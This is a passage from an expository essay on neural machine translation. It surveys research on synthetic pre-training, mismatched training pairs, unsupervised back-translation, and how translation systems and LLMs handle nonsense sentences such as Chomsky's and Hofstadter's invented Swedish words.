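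None of the three purely synthetic tasks improved Turkish–English. The researchers attributed this to its larger real corpus, since pre-training matters less when there is more real data to train on afterwards. That is probably part of the reason, but for Indonesian–Turkish the gain from trees grew with the amount of real data, from 0.4 points with 10,000 pairs to 4.8 with 100,000.

An earlier study got a different result for copying. In *In Neural Machine Translation, What Does Transfer Learning Transfer?* (2020), Aji, Bogoychev and colleagues pre-trained models on random sequences and then fine-tuned them on Burmese–English. Copying raised BLEU from 4.0 to 6.2, and replacing each token with a fixed partner raised it to 7.9. Pre-training on real German–English translation gave 17.8. They note that a still older study, which found no benefit from copying, used separate word vectors for the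 source and target languages, while theirs shared one set. A similar difference might also explain the conflict with He's group. Both groups found that substitution works better than copying.

Aji and colleagues also offer a more mundane explanation for gains like these, which is that the early steps of training are noisy and pre-trained weights make them less so. When they left out the usual gradual increase in the learning rate on a large English–German corpus, a network with random weights scored 0.0 BLEU, while one pre-trained on English–Russian scored 35.6. Some of the benefit of the trees may come from a better starting point. That can't explain all of it, because the copying task also gave the network a trained starting point, and the scores fell.

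The main limit of the experiment is that every model went on to train on real sentences. Training on the trees alone could not have produced a translator, because nothing in them connects an Indonesian word to an English one. In one of the paper's measurements of toxic language, the model pre-trained on fully renamed text and fine-tuned on only 20,000 real German–English pairs produced no toxic words on the test set, although 0.43% of the source sentences contained some. A faithful translator would have come close to that figure, so the model had probably not seen enough real text to learn the words.

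### Real sentences with the wrong partners

In *We wanted a Frankenstein translator and ended up with a bilingual chatbot*, Ugray and Lewis (2017) took about 9.5 million pairs of Spanish and English film subtitles and mismatched them, so that each real sentence was paired with the translation of a different one. They hoped the results would be funny. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had shuffled the labels on 1.2 million pictures and found that a network would memorise them.

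The researchers were a little disappointed with the output, which always seemed bland to them, and only the length of the input seemed to make a real difference. "Necesito un whisky" ("I need a whisky") came out as "I don't know what you're talking about", and "Malkovich Malkovich" produced the same sentence with "You know" in front. A single "Malkovich" produced "honestly guess guess guess guess guess". A long, earnest sentence about the writer's relationship with himself produced another long, earnest sentence, beginning "I'm sure you're aware of the fact that". The same kind of network scored 32.1 BLEU when trained on the same pairs correctly matched.

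This is roughly the behavior the loss should produce in a model that can rely only on the target-side prior. English subtitles are varied, but a translation system searches for the most probable output, which for subtitles is a cliché.

The examples are informal. Ugray and Lewis had also kept only pairs whose Spanish side was at least 40 characters long, so the network had never seen an input as short as "Malkovich" or even "Necesito un whisky". The repetition in "guess guess guess" may have more to do with the short input than with the shuffling. The examples show no sign of memorisation, but the inputs were mostly new, and a test for memorisation would have to use the training sentences.

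According to the blog post, people who built chatbots with the same software had the same trouble, which they called the "I Don't Know" problem. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested the connection in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* A remark in conversation has many more good replies than a sentence has good translations. If that difference makes chatbots' replies dull, shuffling the pairs in a translation corpus should make a system's translations dull too. They used 5.8 million English–German pairs, shuffled a growing share of them, and kept everything else the same.

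| Share of pairs shuffled | BLEU | Output length (% of reference) | Entropy of output words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.2 | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| 25% | 24.4 | 97.9 | 9.81 |
| 50% | 21.1 | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| 75% | 17.2 | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| 100% | 0.024 | 74.0 | 4.46 |

The last column measures, on a logarithmic scale, how widely the output spreads over the vocabulary. The human translations score 10.2. When everything was shuffled, the system wrote short sentences from a small set of common words. Wei and colleagues found that the fully shuffled encoder's internal states tracked the position in the sentence almost perfectly, but say they have no good explanation for this. The finding might be related to Ugray and Lewis's impression that only length mattered.

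The surprising row is the one for 75%. Three pairs in four were wrong, and the system still translated, if not very well. The reason becomes clear from the best possible prediction for such a corpus. A quarter of the time the target is a translation of *x*, and otherwise it is any German sentence at all:

*q*(*y* | *x*) = 0.25 *p*(*y* | *x*) + 0.75 *p*(*y*)

Suppose that a quarter of the training pairs are correct, and that the correct translation of a sentence starts with "Hexen" ("witches") 80% of the time and never with "Die" ("the"). Among German sentences in general, one in 10,000 starts with "Hexen" and one in ten with "Die". "Hexen" then gets a probability of about 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and "Die" gets 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Once the system has written "Hexen", the odds that the pair was correct are about 2,700 to 1 (0.2 to 0.000075), so it relies almost entirely on the source for the rest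 of the sentence. Random errors cancel out in this way because they have no pattern for the network to learn. With no correct pairs, the 0.25 × 0.8 term disappears and only the prior is left.

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, compared mismatched sentence pairs with other kinds of bad training data. A German–English system trained on a clean corpus scored 27.2 BLEU. Adding as many mismatched pairs as there were good ones lowered the score by 1.9 points. Pairs with the source words in random order lowered it by 1.7, and pairs with the target words in random order by 1.1. But adding pairs in which the German sentence was copied as its own translation lowered the score by 24 points, to 3.2. Even when these copies numbered only 5% of the good pairs, the score fell to 17.6.

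The same arithmetic explains why copies do so much more harm. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so even a good model gives any one of them a tiny probability. A 20-word translation whose words each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 0.00004. A sentence has only one exact copy, so if one training pair in 20 is a copy, the copy has a probability of about 0.05, more than a thousand times that of the translation. If beam search keeps the copy among its candidates for the first few tokens, it will output the copy. This fits a finding that Khayrallah and Koehn cite, that copied training data does more harm when the beam is wider.

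A consistent wrong correspondence is therefore far more harmful in training a real system than a lot of random mismatch. Mismatch is also very common. When the two researchers checked 200 pairs from the raw ParaCrawl web corpus by hand, 41% were not translations of each other, and only 23% were fine.

### Structure without paired sentences

In all of these experiments, the model eventually learned which words go together from some real pairs. *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation* (Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla, 2024) used no such pairs. It used back-translation, which trains a system on single-language text. The model translates a sentence from language B into language A, however badly, then learns to recover the original from its own output, and it does the same in the other direction. It also learns to repair damaged sentences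 in each language, which teaches it what normal sentences look like.

Training without paired sentences works surprisingly well on real languages. The model that Guerin's group used had reached 24.65 BLEU on English and French this way. In principle the method could fail, because the training only checks that a sentence translated into the other language and back matches the original. A model that turned every "cat" into "chaise" (chair) and every "chaise" back into "cat" would pass.

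To find out what makes the difference, the researchers built artificial languages, each with 1,374 invented words and a small grammar. A typical sentence is "burse sub lurchifies". Six switches in the grammar set the word order, such as whether an adjective comes before or after its noun. Each language had 100,000 sentences, none paired with a sentence in the other language.

When two languages had the same words and the same grammar, BLEU was above 97. When they shared words but differed in grammar, the score depended on which parts of the sentence changed places. It was 98.7 when the adjective moved, but only 45.4 when the subject swapped places with the whole verb phrase, which is below the 51.0 a system would get by copying its input.

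When the languages had identical grammars but different words, the method failed, with BLEU scores between 2.5 and 6.6. Yet the round trips scored above 70, and when the researchers compared only parts of speech (noun for noun, verb for verb), the scores were between 58 and 76. About a third of the sentences, mostly the shorter ones, had exactly the right structure. Within those sentences, the model consistently gave each word the same wrong translation. The entropy of its choices for a noun was 0.05, where random choice among nouns would give 7.3.

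A small number of real sentence pairs supplies the correspondence that sentence structure does not. Adding 1,000 paired sentences raised BLEU to 96.0, though those sentences alone gave only 31.5. A complete bilingual dictionary gave 72.1. Weaker hints helped much less. When the languages shared 30% of their words, the score reached 23.0, but nearly all the correctly translated words were the shared ones. Giving matching words the same relative frequency produced a score of 10.1.

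Guerin and colleagues suspect that meaning accounts for the rest in real languages. Whatever language people speak, they mention socks with shoes more often than with galaxies. Words with the same meaning therefore appear near similar words in different languages, and a model could use this to match them. They tested a crude version of this idea, in which every sentence drew its content words from one of several topics. With ten topics the score reached 11.9. They count this as a gain of 9.5 points over languages without topics, but the words in this experiment also had realistic frequencies, and frequencies alone had already given 10.1. Better evidence of a real but small effect is that the model put 27% to 39% of words in the right topic, compared with 20% for guessing.

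If their conjecture is right, the patterns of use that come from meaning matter most when the model has no translated sentence pairs to learn from. Translators create the pairs in a parallel corpus by understanding the sentences. A model trained on these pairs can use the translators' matches without working them out from what the words mean.

### The order in which a model learns

The same components appear one after another in ordinary training. In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) trained models on English–German and English–Russian news data and examined the models' translations at many points during training. They also traced each prediction back through the network to estimate how much of it came from the source and how much from the translation so far.

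Early in training, the influence of the source falls. For the first 500 steps, every token in the English–Russian output is one of the ten most frequent. In *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT* (2021), Voita follows one English sentence, "six months of construction works, that's brutal", through this period. The German output is at first the most frequent token repeated, then frequent pairs and triples of words, and then common phrases strung together. Words related to the source begin to appear only after that.

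Up to this point, the model behaves much like one trained on a shuffled corpus. But when the sentence pairs are correct, the model can still lower its loss by using the source, so the source's influence rises again and translation quality improves. BLEU is already good after 20,000 steps, a quarter of the training.

The translations at this stage are close to word for word. One English sentence contained the phrase "axis configuration", which Russian can't express in the same order, and the model left out "configuration". The model learns more complicated reordering slowly. Between steps 40,000 and 80,000, BLEU improved by only 0.4 points and the share of correctly predicted tokens barely changed, but the word order kept shifting towards what is natural in Russian, even after both scores had levelled off. Pre-training on trees may help when real data is scarce partly because it gives the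 network practice in reordering, which it would otherwise learn last.

Voita and colleagues found the same order in an older type of network and in a decoder-only model, which like most LLMs has no separate encoder. The decoder-only model scored nearly as well on BLEU (34.2 against 35.9 for English–Russian), but its reordering was much simpler in the English–German comparison. They suggest that an encoder makes complicated reordering easier to learn because it uses context on both sides of each word. Their decoder-only model was trained only on translation data, so the result is weak evidence about LLMs already trained on much of the web.

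Later work supports the first stage better than the rest. *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found the same early drop in the influence of the source in models trained without paired sentences, but the influence then mostly stayed level or fell slightly. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) used this kind of measurement on models that translate from audio.

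*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), an earlier paper by Voita's group, reports that models trained on more data rely more on the source and less on the prior. It also links this balance to hallucination, which is fluent output with little basis in the source. In training, models continue human translations, but in use they continue their own output. Models that handle this difference poorly rely too much on what they have already generated and are more prone to hallucinate.

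## Absurd sentences made of real words

All five words of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" occur many times in any large parallel corpus, and only the combination is new. A system can translate the words and inflect them according to the target language's grammar, as it does for an ordinary sentence. The difficulty is that the target-side prior gives most of the translated words a low probability given the words that precede them.

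### Chomsky's sentence in French

*Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, a page on the language website Omniglot, collects translations of the sentence into more than 30 languages. One of the French versions is "Les idées vertes incolores dorment furieusement". The table lists it word by word, with each word as one token.

| French word | What the source settles | What French grammar settles | What the prior might favor instead |
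|---|---|---|---|
| Les | plural, from "ideas" | there has to be an article | nothing; "Les" is a very common opening |
| idées | the noun | its place before the color adjectives | any more frequent noun |
| vertes | the color | feminine plural ending | "noires" ("idées noires" are gloomy thoughts) |
| incolores | "colorless" | plural ending | a verb, such as "sont" ("are") |
| dorment | the verb | third person plural | "sont" again |
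| furieusement | the adverb | its form never changes | "profondément" ("deeply") |

The English sentence has no word corresponding to "Les", so the decoder has to supply an article and make it plural before it has written the noun. The English also doesn't mark gender. "Vertes" is feminine because "idées" is, so the decoder has to base that ending on the noun it has already written.

Correspondence also leaves some freedom. The other French version uses "sans couleur" ("without color"), which needs no agreement. For the adverb, one German version uses "heftig" (violently) and the other uses "wütend" (angrily). Vietnamese "xanh" covers both green and blue, so the Vietnamese version offers optional words that narrow it to green.

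The last word is where the prior resists most. Suppose that after "Les idées vertes incolores dorment", French text alone would give "profondément" a probability of 0.2 and "furieusement" 0.00001. The prior then favors "profondément" by 20,000 to 1. Suppose also that when translators wrote "furieusement", the source had "furiously" 30% of the time, and that when they wrote "profondément", it had "furiously" one time in a million. By Bayes' rule, the odds for "furieusement" once the source is known are

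(0.00001 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.000001) = 15

So the odds favor the absurd word by 15 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the source can outweigh a very strong prior, as long as translators hardly ever use the more usual word for this source word. If bad sentence pairs raised the rate for "profondément" to one in 10,000, the odds would fall to 0.15, and the system would choose "profondément" ("deeply") instead.

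The prior can also lead a system to drop unlikely words, as in "Les idées vertes dorment furieusement", which omits "colorless". Ugray and Lewis gave the system they had trained on correctly matched subtitles a long Spanish sentence about the director David Lynch that ended with "mythological paranoias about good and evil" in American history. The English translation had only "right and wrong in American history", omitting the strangest words, "mythological paranoias". They attribute such omissions to the search's tendency to select shorter outputs.

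### Why the literal translation is correct

In *De quelques idées vertes qui ont dormi furieusement*, Vandendorpe (1990) argues that Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a chain of contradictions. Nothing can be both colorless and green, ideas have no color and do not sleep, and nobody sleeps furiously. A French translation in which the ideas slept deeply would lose the last of these contradictions, which are the purpose of the sentence.

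A literal translation also leaves readers free to find their own meaning in the sentence, while a system that replaced it with a sensible one would choose a reading for everybody. Many people have found a meaning, and Vandendorpe recounts several attempts. The linguist Roman Jakobson took "colorless green" to mean pale green and the furious sleep to be a kind of frenzy. The literary theorist Wolfgang Iser saw a dream changing from black and white to color. The linguist Robert Martin read it as "we have given up on going to the country", which depends on the French idiom "se mettre au vert" and so works only in translation. Vandendorpe doubts that this reading will convince many people.

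Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked people and LLMs to judge sentences from five data sets of semantically deviant text. The human raters considered only a few sentences true nonsense. They considered most at worst anomalous, meaning that a suitable context could make sense of them, and LLMs were good at writing such contexts. A translator who sees only one odd sentence usually can't tell whether the rest of the document explains it.

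### Grammar without sense

To get the endings right, a network has to track grammar without help from the meaning. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks can do this in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They used language models, which have no source sentence, so the experiment applies only to the decoder's side of translation. The networks were recurrent (an older design that reads one word at a time), and each learned from about 90 million words of Wikipedia.

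The researchers tested models on number agreement between words at least three words apart. They took real sentences from grammatically annotated collections and made nine nonsensical versions of each, replacing every content word with a random one of the same part of speech and grammatical features but keeping the function words. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". For this sentence, a model passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

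| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of real sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| Network, real sentences (% correct) | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Network, nonsensical sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Word-sequence model, nonsensical sentences | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

The last row shows a model that relies on counts of sequences of up to five words, and its accuracy is close to chance. Chomsky's argument was about this kind of model. The network lost between 6.6 and 13.9 points when the sentences stopped making sense, so meaning or familiar word combinations helped it, but most of its accuracy didn't depend on them.

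Native Italian speakers took the same test, seeing each sentence up to the critical word and choosing between the singular and the plural. They were right 94.5% of the time on real sentences and 88.4% on nonsense. Their accuracy fell about as much as the network's and was only two or three points higher. They also tended to have trouble with the same sentences. In a phrase that means "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both the people and the network usually chose the plural form of "pedestrian", which agrees with "rules" instead of "orchard".

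The English result is the least reliable because it covers only 41 sentences and two constructions. In one construction, the network did better on nonsense (82.5%) than on real text (67.5%), because real English has many forms that could be either a noun or a verb, and the substitution procedure left most of them out.

On the nonsensical sentences, the networks never ranked either form of the critical word first, because they gave frequent, plausible words higher probabilities. A language model would hardly ever write "finds" there, but it still gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". In translation, the source sentence supplies the unlikely word, and this preference is enough to give it the right ending.

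*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) looked at meaning as well as form, testing language models on ordinary events and on versions with the participants' roles swapped. Swapping a person and a thing usually gives an impossible event, such as "the laptop bought the teacher", whereas swapping two people may give one that is merely unusual. The models separated impossible events from possible ones more reliably than unlikely events from likely ones. If a decoder's prior works the same way, it should weigh more heavily against the laptop sentence than against an unusual event between two people.

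### When the usual replaces the unusual

The calculation above gave "furieusement" because translators almost never write "profondément" for "furiously". They translate speeds less consistently. When the source was "Mi hermano estaba conduciendo a 100 km/h", the normally trained system of Ugray and Lewis wrote "My brother was driving at 60 miles an hour", which is close to correct (100 km/h is 62 mph). Its other translations suggest that it had not learned to convert units. It turned "cien km/h", the same speed in words, into "a hundred miles an hour", and 85 km/h into "85 miles an hour". For 102 km/h it produced only the token for an unknown word.

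The system had apparently learned that "100" before "km/h" goes with "60", presumably because subtitle writers often convert round speeds for American viewers. It had no rule for other numbers, and people in English subtitles say "miles an hour". Similar errors still appear in translated data. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a Danish school maths problem that changed a boy's distance from school from 2 miles to 3 km, and a legal question that changed 200 acres to 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. In a Slovenian test, the answers "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" were both translated as the second.

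The prior can also override the source when a sentence mentions a person's job. According to *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022), systems tend to ignore the gender given in the source and use the stereotypical one for the occupation.

"The man bit the dog" is a harder case because it has the same words as the more plausible "The dog bit the man", and only the grammar distinguishes them. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) found that the meanings of the words alone usually show who did what to whom. Training therefore rewards attention to grammatical roles on only a minority of clauses.

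This hardly matters between English and French, because both languages put the subject first, and translating in order gives "L'homme a mordu le chien". German is a better test. "Den Hund biss der Mann" also means that the man bit the dog, but the dog comes first and only the articles mark the roles. A system that followed word order would get it wrong, and so would one that relied on what usually happens. *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* (2021) presents a test of 7,200 sentences designed to isolate the use of grammar, with pairs such as "The president thanks the minister" and its reverse. Both are plausible, so a system can't rely on its prior to get the roles right, but the test doesn't cover sentences whose meaning contradicts the prior.

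Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, tested whether translation systems repair a source sentence or follow it, though mostly with broken sentences. They changed the word order of English sentences in 16 ways, from swapping nouns to reversing the whole sentence, and translated the results into seven languages with OPUS models, a public family of encoder-decoders. They compared each output with two references: the correct translation of the original sentence, which an output would match if the system had repaired the source, and that translation with its words rearranged in the same way, which an output would match if the system had followed the source. In all seven languages, outputs were generally closer to the correct translation, most strongly when the changes swapped or moved particular parts of speech.

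The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. A careful translation of a sentence with swapped nouns would adjust articles and endings, so it would differ from a mechanically rearranged reference. When a sentence is in random order, the user may also want it repaired. Parthasarathi and colleagues give language learners, who need to see their own mistakes, and poetry as examples of where repair does harm. They suspect that the repairs come from familiar word sequences that survived the scrambling.

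The closest thing to a direct test on absurd sentences came about by accident. For a competition on common sense, *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020) machine-translated English statements into Czech, many of them deliberately nonsensical. The researchers suspected that the system would turn nonsense into something more probable, but only two of the first 100 translations were completely wrong. One of these turned a sensible sentence into an absurd one, in which a woman put mustard on a dog made of corn instead of on a corn dog. The sample is small and the researchers didn't test their suspicion further, but the result suggests that systems rarely normalised whole sentences, even in 2020.

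### What large language models do

No one seems to have measured in a controlled test how often current LLMs translate absurd sentences literally, change them to make sense, or point out that they don't. Chomsky's own sentence would be a poor test because it and its translations are probably in the models' web training data. New sentences made with the method of Gulordava's group would work better.

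LLMs can repair a strange source sentence. *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) gives an example in which a speech recognition system transcribed a speaker as condemning "Hamas and his bala" and groups that "kill innocence". The encoder-decoder NLLB-200 translated this literally into German, with "seine Bala" and "Unschuld töten". Llama-3, an LLM, wrote "Hezbollah" and "unschuldige Menschen" ("innocent people"), which is obviously what the speaker meant. In a poem about people who kill innocence, though, changing "innocence" to "innocent people" would be a mistranslation, and the sentence alone may not show whether the wording is an error.

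LLMs show a related weakness in reasoning tasks. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that LLMs often fell back on stored knowledge when a problem required them to assume something different. Simple further training didn't reliably fix this and often damaged what the models knew. Translation should be easier, because the model only has to restate the false assumption, not draw conclusions from it.

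Other results suggest that models translate too literally. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) had expert translators examine LLM translations from English to Chinese and from German to English. Every model made a significant number of errors by sticking too closely to the source, and the output became more natural when the models refined their own translations. If the source sentence is absurd, however, asking for more natural wording could remove the absurdity.

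In literary translation, the conflict between fluency and faithfulness is measurable. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) scored 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. A classifier measured how much each paragraph resembled writing that was not a translation, and an automatic metric estimated its faithfulness to the source. Paragraphs that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. This was true of human translators and Google Translate, but the effect was weaker and often not significant for TranslateGemma, the LLM in the comparison. So by these measures, the newer kind of system doesn't necessarily lose more faithfulness as its output becomes more natural.

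LLMs still make errors about who did what. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited LLM translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and classified 169 major errors among the most deviant outputs. Of these, 22 confused the agent or another role and 18 got a negation wrong. Grok 4.3 made 10 of the role errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 6, while GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors of any kind. The counts don't show whether the wrong version was usually the more plausible one, which is what the prior would predict.

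LLMs can also point out that something is wrong. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) scrambled the instruction to translate until people could hardly read it, as in "Reaajaky fgo trormm". The models sometimes asked for clarification or returned an error message. They often translated anyway, in many cases after trying to correct the instruction or decode it like a cipher. The source sentence was intact, so the experiment shows only that LLMs will sometimes flag garbled text, and an absurd but grammatical sentence gives them less reason to object.

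### New combinations of known words

Translation systems constantly have to translate combinations of words that never occurred in training, and absurd sentences are an extreme case. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, found this to be a serious weakness. They trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 short English–French pairs that began with phrases like "I am" or "he is". They also taught it the new word "daxy" in only one sentence, "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"). When they tested it on eight other sentences containing the word, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", it translated only one correctly.

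*On Compositionality in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) repeated the experiment and found that the encoder's final state did not record that "daxy" was in the sentence. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) raised the score from one in eight to five in eight with a modified network. The other three translations were also correct French but didn't match the reference. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (2021) used a model with built-in grammar rules, but still called its results on this task largely negative. One of its changes improved BLEU but worsened the results on "daxy".

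We can't learn much about a real translation system from eight sentences and a tiny corpus. CoGnition is a larger test that uses English–Chinese sentences in which familiar words form new phrases. *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (2024) lists earlier systems that mistranslated between 20.2% and 28.4% of these phrases. The error rate was 48.3% to 62.9% under a stricter score that also requires consistency across contexts. Pre-training on general text helps. In *LexMatcher* (2024), a fine-tuned LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters clearly outperformed the earlier translation models. Giving an LLM eight examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, did not work well. LLaMA2 is old by now, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

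Even ordinary sentences could cause problems for the systems of 2020. In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) made 10,000 trivial edits to ordinary test sentences for translation between English and German. They deleted or inserted a common word, changed a number slightly, or swapped "he" and "she". Human judges compared the translations before and after the edit in 400 cases. The quality changed in 26% of the variations for a recurrent model and 19% for a Transformer, the design on which today's LLMs are based.

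Some small edits changed the translation in bizarre ways. "Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden" ("I am relieved and humble") came out as "I am easier and modest", but adding "sehr" ("very") before the last word led the model to translate "erleichtert" correctly as "relieved". A German report of an accident mentioned a coach with 43 elderly passengers. When the number was 45, the English described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". The model seems to have completed the familiar expression "45-year-old" instead of following the source. Fadaee and Monz point out that their edits could also produce absurd numbers, such as a birth date of October 34th, but that these hardly affect translation.

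Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, asked which of these changes are real errors. They trained English–Dutch Transformers on corpora of 1 million to 69 million sentence pairs, changed one noun in a sentence and checked whether the rest of the translation stayed the same. It often changed, even when the noun was in a separate clause joined by "and". Of the changes they examined by hand, 40% involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were harmless rephrasings, and most of the rest reflected an ambiguity in the source. In a related test with synonyms, the models occasionally translated "doughnut" or "donut" as "ezel" (donkey) in a sentence about a king eating one. Models with more training data were more consistent, and more of their inconsistencies were harmless.

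The test of idioms by Dankers and colleagues is the most relevant to absurd text. Early in training, their models translated idioms word for word, and only later learned idiomatic translations, such as the Dutch "uit het hoofd" (literally "from the head") for "by heart". But when an idiom was surrounded by ten random words, the trained models went back to the literal translation for nearly all of the 20 idioms. Without a familiar context, they translated word for word, which gives the correct translation of Chomsky's sentence but is usually a mistake for an idiom.

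## Invented words: from spelling guesses to recovered meaning

Every word in Chomsky's sentence has a usual translation that a system can learn from its corpus. An invented word has none, so the system can use only the word's letters, its ending and the surrounding words. In August 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote a paragraph full of invented words for his own amusement, then tried it on three public translation services.

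The paragraph looks and sounds Swedish. Hofstadter explains in the journal Inference that he kept real pronouns, articles and conjunctions, along with "inte" ("not") and a few other short words. He made up the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but gave them real Swedish prefixes and suffixes. He ran the text through Google Translate and DeepL on August 15, and a friend added a version from the Chinese company Baidu a day later. The table shows the three systems' translations and Hofstadter's own for one phrase, "och sen med de inluppta trämplissorna blybbade det otvickligt".

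| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| Hofstadter | "and then, with the inlooped tramplezes, it blubbed untwickly" |
| Baidu | "and then with the stuffed wooden bundles it certainly embarrassed" |
| DeepL | "and then with the drums in, it leaded uncomfortably" |
| Google Translate | "and then with the slivers of wood thrown in, it remained undisturbed" |

Hofstadter thinks a faithful translation has to consist of invented English words, and that they should be funny, because a Swede would see at once that the originals are not Swedish and would laugh. Google's version is the most fluent of the three, but it fails this test as badly as the others.

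Human translators don't always pass this test either. In the comments on Language Log's *Your gigantic crocodile!* (2017), a blog post about strange output from Google Translate, a reader recalled that German versions of "Jabberwocky" tended to use existing German words, while French ones made up new words. One German version translates "slithy" as "schlichte" ("plain"), which keeps the sound of Carroll's word but loses its hint of slime. The machines, by contrast, seem to have matched Hofstadter's words to similar Swedish ones and translated the meaning of those, which lost the sound of the original.

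### From a made-up word to an English one

Hofstadter thinks the services treated the invented words as misspelled Swedish and "corrected" them. He inferred this from their output because he couldn't look inside them. The general design of NMT systems allows a more detailed explanation, though parts of it are also guesswork.

The systems are designed to split words that are not in their vocabulary into subwords, so "Trämplissorna" reaches the encoder in pieces. Nobody outside the companies knows which pieces, but "trä" ("wood") and "-orna" (a plural ending that includes "the") are good candidates because both are common in Swedish.

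A word that shares pieces with known words probably gets a vector close to theirs. The translations are evidence of this. "Träflisorna" means "the wood chips" and differs from Hofstadter's word by only a few letters, which would explain Google's "slivers of wood". "Trä" ("wood") alone could have produced Baidu's "wooden bundles". The first three letters of "blybbade" spell the Swedish word for the metal lead, and DeepL translated it as "leaded". Baidu's "embarrassed" may come from "blyg" ("shy").

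The ending "-orna" marks a plural noun, "-ade" a past-tense verb and "-ligt" usually an adverb. All three services produced a plural noun and a past-tense verb in the right places, and two produced an adverb. It is also an inference that they used the endings, but a safer one, because the endings occur on thousands of real words and have regular English counterparts. Position helps too, because a noun is expected after the real words "med de" ("with the").

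The decoder must then write something, and its training makes real words much more probable than new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives "undisturbed" a probability of 0.02 after "it remained". To write "untwickly" instead, it would have to choose several pieces in turn, say "un", "tw", "ick" and "ly", with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Their product is 0.000025, so the real word is 800 times as probable, even though hardly anything in the source supports it. The problem is general, because an invented word could have many spellings, and they all share whatever probability the decoder gives to inventing one.

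The services did produce a few new words. DeepL turned "ledvist" into "ledvish", much as Hofstadter might have done, and Google turned "fjöllsidorna" into "fjöllsides", translating only the second half. Copying is easier than inventing because there is only one way to copy a string, and systems learn to copy from names. Some copying seems to have gone wrong partway through. For the non-word "vulle", which looks like a misspelling of "ville" ("wanted"), Baidu wrote "vulture". The Swedish for vulture is "gam", so the resemblance must be to the English word. Perhaps the decoder copied the first letters and then completed them as an English word.

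### Where the systems agree

All three translations begin "and then with the", because the Swedish words there are real. They also agree in some places where Hofstadter thought he had written nonsense but had used parts of real Swedish words. He made up the word "gnålfritt" and suggested "gnollfree" as a translation. Google has "free of whining", DeepL "whine-free" and Baidu "whining-free". These translations are right, since "gnål" is Swedish for whining and "-fritt" means "free". For "skvallrutor", all three have some form of "gossip", which is "skvaller" in Swedish.

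For "otvickligt", by contrast, the services give "undisturbed", "uncomfortably" and "certainly". The spelling doesn't clearly suggest any Swedish word, so the choice depends on each system's training data and vocabulary. Such disagreement roughly measures how little the source determines the translation. A reader who saw only one version wouldn't notice this, because Google's "undisturbed" looks as definite as its "free of whining". Comparing systems isn't a reliable test for nonsense, though, since they can also translate idioms and ambiguous sentences differently.

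Something similar happens inside language models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models. None was a translation system, and the largest had about 7 billion parameters. Each model turns a sentence into a vector. For every pair of sentences in a set of 750, Wu and Khosla measured the distance between the two vectors, then correlated one model's distances with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean both models rank all the pairs in the same order of similarity.

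Agreement was highest for natural sentences. It fell to about 0.48 when a made-up word replaced a single noun, verb or adjective, and to 0.34 when made-up words replaced all the content words. Shuffled lists of real content words scored 0.38, and lists of made-up words scored 0.31. Models therefore agree less about text with invented words, as the three services did. But 0.31 is surprisingly high for lists with no grammar or meaning. Some of the agreement must come from something else, perhaps the input's length or spelling. The order of the lowest three scores may not mean much, because the differences between them were smaller on a second set of sentences written by other researchers.

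### Why repairing odd words usually works

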